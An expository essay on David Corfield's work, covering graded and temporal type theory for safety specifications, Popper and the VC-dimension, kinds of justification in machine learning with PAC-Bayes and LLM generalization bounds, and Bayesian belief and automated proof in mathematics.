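As a type, the requirement is Π(w : W_10) Π(t : Time) (Level(w, t) ≤ 100). The controller meets it because it opens the inlet only when the level is 90 cm or below. It would fail □_11, because 11 cm of water could raise the level from 90 to 101 cm. The inlet normally adds 5 cm, so the grade of 10 shows that the guarantee would hold even if the inlet added twice as much.

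Computer scientists also use grades to count resources. Dominic Orchard, who was Corfield's colleague at Kent, describes a programming language in *Quantitative program reasoning in Granule via graded modal types*. In this language, a type can specify how many times a program must use a piece of data, and software checks this automatically. An engineer could, for instance, give a program permission to open a valve exactly once. In *Modal Dependent Type Theory*, a research proposal he wrote after the book, Corfield reports Orchard's finding that two graded logics from the early 1970s, by the philosophers Lou Goble and Kit Fine, are instances of Orchard's system.

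Probabilities are harder to use as grades. If each of two pumps works with probability 0.99, the chance that both work is at least 0.98, but the exact figure depends on whether they tend to fail together.

Corfield ran into this problem long before the ARIA project. In *Progic* (2007), he asked whether category theory offers a natural way to join probability to first-order logic. Baez tried to build one from the probability monad, then realised that he had confused averaging, which combines states, with "and" and "or", which combine propositions. Corfield proposed giving each dog a probability of being a poodle, say 0.4 for Rex and 0.8 for Fifi, but pointed out that these numbers don't determine the chance that both are poodles. If the dogs have the same owner, learning that Rex is a poodle makes it more likely that Fifi is one too.

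Corfield mentioned another Kent colleague, Jon Williamson, who chooses the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. This can be dangerous in safety work. If engineers know only that each of two pumps fails 1% of the time, the rule treats the failures as independent and puts the chance of a double failure at 1 in 10,000. But if the pumps always fail together because they share a power supply, the true chance is 1 in 100.

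In his research proposal, Corfield set aside six months each for graded, probabilistic and temporal type theory, and he planned a second book. He appears not to have published that book, or any paper on graded modality or temporal type theory since 2024. His work on those two topics is still mostly in slides and notes.

### Would ordinary modal logic do the job?

A simpler logic would often be enough. When each P(w) is just true or false, Corfield's "necessarily" has its textbook meaning, "true in every world". The rephrased donkey sentence is true in the same cases as Sundholm's version. "The level never exceeds 100 cm" needs only the operator "always" from standard temporal logic, and existing software can check such claims automatically for systems with finitely many states. By contrast, no program can decide, for every type in a dependent type theory, whether it has an element.

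Dependent types are more useful when a requirement refers back to particular components, or when a proof has to supply a plan. They also let programs, specifications and certificates be written in one language. Klev, in *Propositions as Types*, argues on independent grounds that treating propositions as types gives logic more expressive and deductive power. That is a reason to adopt the dependent types in Corfield's proposal, but it doesn't support the homotopy part.

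When the book came out, Corfield said he had his "work cut out" getting philosophers to move beyond minor variations on first-order logic and set theory. A reviewer in *History and Philosophy of Logic* called the title "perhaps intimidating" (*Modal Homotopy Type Theory*, 2022). The review in the mathematical database zbMATH, *Modal homotopy type theory*, describes the book's aim as a new fundamental language for linguistics, metaphysics and mathematics. Corfield's case for the language did not include safety engineering.

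The best evidence for using such a language in safety work comes from people other than Corfield. *Temporal Type Theory* (Schultz and Spivak, 2017) develops a type theory of behaviour over time that includes the standard temporal logics. It can also describe systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches, such as a tank with a valve. *A higher-order temporal logic for dynamical systems* (Spivak, Schultz and Vasilakopoulou, 2018) applies this theory to the US airspace, where aircraft have to keep a safe distance from each other although they generally cannot communicate directly. Neither project depends on homotopy types, so their success would support only part of Corfield's proposal.

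In his nLab notes on time, last revised in 2021, Corfield defines "since" and "until" using intervals with a beginning and an end. The sentences he wants the theory to express include one about a railway crossing, where the barrier starts to close when a train passes one sensor and starts to open a while after the train passes a second. This is close to a real safety requirement, but he doesn't translate it into the formal language.

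### One language or many?

By April 2026, Corfield was asking which formal languages applied category theorists should promote. He listed seven, including modal homotopy type theory, plain dependent type theory, a "directed" homotopy type theory and a type theory for relatives of the double categories used in DOTS. "Perhaps we need to inhabit a polyglottal world", he concluded. But ARIA had asked the theorists for a common foundation, so using several languages would require reliable translations between them.

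Corfield cites Owen Griffiths and Alexander Paseau as opponents of pluralism, who argue in *One True Logic* (2022) that there is a single correct logic. The logic they favour allows infinitely long sentences, which nobody could write in a specification. So even if they are right about which arguments are valid, engineers would still need several practical languages.

Their disagreement with pluralists matters more when a result passes from one language to another. Suppose someone proves by contradiction that pump A or pump B works. In classical logic, the proof is valid even if nobody knows which one works. In a constructive logic, such as basic homotopy type theory, a proof of "A works or B works" has to identify one that does. A controller that needs the name of a working pump as input cannot use the classical proof.

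The modal part of Corfield's logic offers a possible solution. His research proposal describes a family of modal type theories as "interlinked arenas of reasoning", with modal operators that carry results from one arena to another. The classical result could enter the constructive arena as "it is not the case that neither pump works", which is true but doesn't identify a working pump for the controller.

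## What did he conclude about machines that learn and machines that prove?

An engineer with a proof certificate knows why a system is safe, at least in the model. Corfield's earlier work deals with cases where nobody has a proof. In Tübingen he asked how far to trust a rule that a machine has learned from examples. Before that, he asked how mathematicians can reasonably believe an unproved statement, and how computers could help them.

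### Popper and the VC-dimension

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares this idea with the VC-dimension, a measure that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis devised for learning machines.

A learning machine picks one classifier from a class, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane into a + side and a − side. The class "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points + or −, some classifier in the class gives those labels. The class's VC-dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

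The VC dimension of lines in the plane is 3. Three points that form a triangle have 2^3 = 8 labellings with + and −, and a line can produce each of them. Lines can't produce every labelling of four points. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Otherwise, at least one point lies between or inside the others, and no line separates it from the rest.

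Popper's own measure, the dimension of a theory, is the number d such that no d observations could refute the theory, but some set of d + 1 could. For example, the theory that a line separates the + points from the − points can never be refuted by two distinct points, but three points in a row labelled + − + refute it, so its Popper dimension is 2. The VC-dimension depends on the points that are easiest for the theory to fit, while the Popper dimension depends on the hardest. The VC-dimension rises to 4 for planes in three-dimensional space, but the Popper dimension stays at 2.

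Corfield and his co-authors consider two explanations for the mismatch. One is that Popper made a mistake. He gave the theory that all planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, but three points in a straight line would refute it, so by his own definition its dimension is two. Allowing for imprecise measurements raises it only to three.

Or perhaps Popper was thinking of a different activity, since his scientist looks for counterexamples, while a learning machine usually takes whatever data arrive. Suppose someone claims that a plane can separate men from women by weight, height and waist size. A scientist has found a woman who measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man who measures 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. The scientist should now look for a woman who measures 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the claim, because the man's point would lie on a straight line between the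 two women's points.

This reading also explains another difference. Extending a theory to more cases makes it easier to refute, which Popper counted in its favour. But extending a class of classifiers to more points can raise its VC-dimension and never lower it, because there are more sets to shatter. In *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, Seldin and Schölkopf (2013) pursued the idea of active testing by studying learners that choose a point and ask for its label. They found concepts there that are closer to Popper's, "although still distant".

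Corfield and colleagues conclude that, on either reading, Popper had no account of how far to trust a well-tested theory. He denied that passing a test makes a theory more probable, yet everyone relies on astronomers to predict the next eclipse. The three authors suggest that statistical learning theory might have satisfied him, because it deals with how accurate a rule will probably be, not with whether the rule is probably true.

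Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives a standard result of this kind. If h is the VC-dimension and n the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − η:

true error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / n]

For the planes that separate men from women, h = 4. With 10,000 people and η = 0.05, the square root is about 0.065. So if a plane misclassifies 5% of the sample, we can be 95% confident that it misclassifies at most 11.5% of the population.

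But the formula assumes that new cases come independently from the same distribution as the sample, so the 11.5% limit may fail in a country where people are taller. Popper admired Einstein for predicting what would happen in conditions that nobody had yet tested. The formula doesn't help with such predictions, so it fills only part of the gap that Corfield and his co-authors found.

### A slip about sine curves

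Popper also linked a theory's simplicity to having few adjustable parameters. Corfield and colleagues reply with the classifiers sign(sin bx), whose only parameter is b. They write that this class shatters any finite set of distinct points along the x-axis, which isn't quite right. Burges shows that the class cannot give the equally spaced points x, 2x, 3x and 4x the labels + + − +. If δ is the angle bx after removing whole turns, the label at x requires δ to be between 0 and π, the label at 2x requires it to be below π/2, and the label at 3x then requires it to be above π/3. That puts 4δ between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the label at 4x must be −.

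The VC-dimension is still infinite, because the class only needs to shatter one set of each size. For the points 0.1 and 0.01, these values of b produce all four labellings:

| Label at 0.1 | Label at 0.01 | b |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | π |
| − | + | 11π |
| + | − | 101π |
| − | − | 111π |

Each extra digit of b/π controls how one point is classified, so the same method works for 0.001, 0.0001 and as many more points as needed. The argument against counting parameters therefore holds.

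The correction does help Popper, though. A scientist who can choose where to look needs only four observations to refute the sine theory, so the theory is easy to falsify on the active reading. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) shows more generally that every class with finite VC-dimension is falsifiable in a sense close to Popper's, but that a falsifiable class can have infinite VC-dimension.

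### Four kinds of justification

A limit on the error rate is only one reason to trust a learning method. In *Varieties of Justification in Machine Learning* (2010), Corfield sorted the reasons into four kinds, which rest on different assumptions:

| Kind | What it offers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ESTIMATE | a figure for the expected error | a reasonable statistical model and prior probabilities |
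| BOUND | an upper limit on the error, with a stated confidence | new cases come from the same distribution as the training data |
| RELATIVE | a result almost as good as the best in a class of rivals | little or nothing about the data, but the class needs a good member for the result to be useful |
| CONSISTENT | an error that approaches the lowest possible as data accumulate | a stable distribution and an unlimited supply of data |

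The differences matter in practice. If the best of ten weather forecasters is wrong 40% of the time, a RELATIVE guarantee of nearly matching that forecaster is of little use. A CONSISTENT method may still perform badly after 5,000 examples.

Corfield's example of an error bound comes from Matthias Seeger, who trained a Bayesian classifier on 5,000 handwritten digits. Its measured error rate was 1.95%, and the theory guaranteed a rate no higher than 7.6%. The bound is almost four times the measured rate but still informative.

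Corfield thought that Bayesians were best placed to bring the four kinds into one framework. Seeger's method, PAC-Bayes, shows why this is plausible. It starts from a prior, as a Bayesian would, but produces a bound that holds even if the prior is badly wrong. A poor prior only makes the bound looser, so someone who rejects Bayesian philosophy can still accept the result. PAC-Bayes therefore doesn't show that Bayesian philosophy is right.

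### Bounds for large neural networks

Corfield wrote these papers when kernel methods were at their height, and the VC-dimension has become less useful since. With 10,000 examples, the square root in Burges's formula exceeds 1 once the VC-dimension passes about 3,700. The formula then guarantees only that the error rate is below some figure over 100%, which theorists call a vacuous bound. A neural network's VC-dimension grows with its number of parameters, and language models have billions of them.

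Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that the comparison between Popper and the VC-dimension does not hold for these networks. They also note that the VC-dimension measures a whole class of functions, while Popper was interested in the simplicity of a single hypothesis. They connect Popper instead to the training process, which keeps rejecting functions that fit the data badly and tends to favour simpler ones.

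PAC-Bayes has lasted better. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it and some related methods explain why large networks can do well on new data, because they take account of how simple the chosen network is, and not only of how many others the machine might have chosen. One version measures simplicity by C, the number of bits needed to store the network in compressed form. With probability at least 1 − δ:

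true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose a network makes no errors on 10,000 training examples. If it compresses to 1,000 bits, its true error is at most about 19%, with 95% confidence. If it compresses only to 100,000 bits, the limit is 186%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used this approach to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

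Similar results now exist for language models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived bounds for pretraining that get tighter as models and their training data grow together. Some bounds are only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, compared with 15.62 bits for guessing. With a smaller sample, its bound is worse than guessing.

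Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained a stronger result in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They studied language models that learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a large "teacher" update to a model, then trained a tiny update to imitate it. The tiny updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the compressed models' actual accuracy. The guarantee covers only the compressed model, and only questions from the same distribution as the training questions, so it does not apply if the environment changes between training and use.

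An engineer with spare data can often get a better guarantee by testing the model on examples that weren't used in training, because the penalty for complexity then disappears. With 10,000 such examples, the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence, compared with 19 points in the compression example. So the newer bounds are more useful for explaining why networks generalise than for certifying a particular one. Neither method gives a guarantee like the water tank's certificate, which covers every pattern of demand its model allows, however unlikely.

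### Belief without proof

Corfield's interest in Bayesian reasoning began with mathematics. In 2001 he and Jon Williamson edited *Foundations of Bayesianism*, a collection about treating probabilities as degrees of belief. Its contributors, who included critics, discussed how well this works in statistics, artificial intelligence, science and mathematics. In his chapter, *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, Corfield asked whether Bayesianism could describe how mathematicians judge unproved statements.

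He built on George Pólya, a mathematician who studied how mathematicians guess at results before proving them. One of Pólya's patterns is that a conjecture becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out to be true. By Bayes's rule, if a conjecture A implies B, the probability of A given B is P(A)/P(B), so confirming B raises the probability of A more when B seemed less likely beforehand. If a mathematician gives A a probability of 0.3, confirming B raises it to only 0.33 if B had a probability of 0.9, but to 0.75 if B had a probability of 0.4.

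Standard Bayesianism requires people to be certain of every logical truth. Someone who cannot calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of π might sensibly give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that it is 7. But the definition of π already settles the digit, so an ideal Bayesian must answer 0 or 1. Similarly, a theorem would have probability 1 before anyone had proved it, so Pólya's reasoning could not make it more probable.

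Corfield called this "something of a paradox", because Pólya's work had influenced leading Bayesians, including Edwin Jaynes and Judea Pearl. He later argued that Bayesians could not avoid the problem by excluding mathematics, because physicists sometimes have to test a theory through a mathematical prediction they cannot yet prove. He thought it would be extravagant to have one calculus for their uncertainty about nature and another for their uncertainty about mathematics.

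The mathematician Timothy Gowers has since offered a way to make sense of such probabilities in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?* (2023). He agrees with Pólya that mathematicians update their beliefs in a broadly Bayesian way, but he thinks their probabilities are less about whether a statement is true than about whether there is a reason for it to be true. He connects the two through a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising statement will not be true unless it is true for a reason. This makes the beliefs easier to understand but doesn't provide a rule for calculating them. It also doesn't fit the example of the digit of π well, because nobody expects there to be a reason why the digit is 7.

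### Machines that prove

In 2003 Corfield discussed computers in two chapters of *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*. He distinguished programs that imitate human mathematicians, for example by planning a proof before filling in the steps, from programs that exploit computers' strength in matching and rewriting strings of symbols.

Rewriting alone can prove that, in some systems, the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Suppose multiplication is associative, e is its identity, and every element multiplied by itself gives e. Then (xy)(xy) = e. Multiplying both sides by x on the left and y on the right gives xxyxyy = xey. Replacing xx and yy with e, then removing every e, gives yx = xy. A program can find this proof by trying replacements, without understanding why anyone would care about the result.

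The greatest success of this approach at the time was EQP, a program that in 1996 settled a question Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. It proved that a short set of axioms he had proposed was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Corfield's chapter on such programs, *Communicating with automated theorem provers*, opens with the New York Times headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power".

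The following chapter, *Automated conjecture formation*, is about programs that propose statements for others to prove. It starts from an old philosophical doubt about whether anyone could build an "inductive machine", which would turn observations into a suitable hypothesis. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says the two chapters highlight the "still-huge gaps" between how computers and humans do mathematics, and show how little anyone understands about how ordinary mathematicians reason.

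This description of what computers can prove is now badly out of date. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Lean can check a version of the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which is hard to describe as the result of a large search through strings of symbols.

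There are other cases like it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This suggests that AI's strength is not mainly in finding counterexamples, where a machine can try many cases.

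Corfield does not seem to have commented publicly on these proofs. They do not refute everything in his chapters, because a machine can solve a problem without working on it as a person would. Djbinder also ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, so people had already decided they were worth solving. In his book, Corfield is at least as interested in that decision and in how mathematicians come up with the concepts a good conjecture needs, and a count of solved problems cannot measure either.

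The new proofs could, however, test his account of belief. Mathematicians had opinions about many of these problems before AI settled them. If their degrees of belief were well calibrated, about nine in ten of the statements they thought 90% likely should have turned out true.
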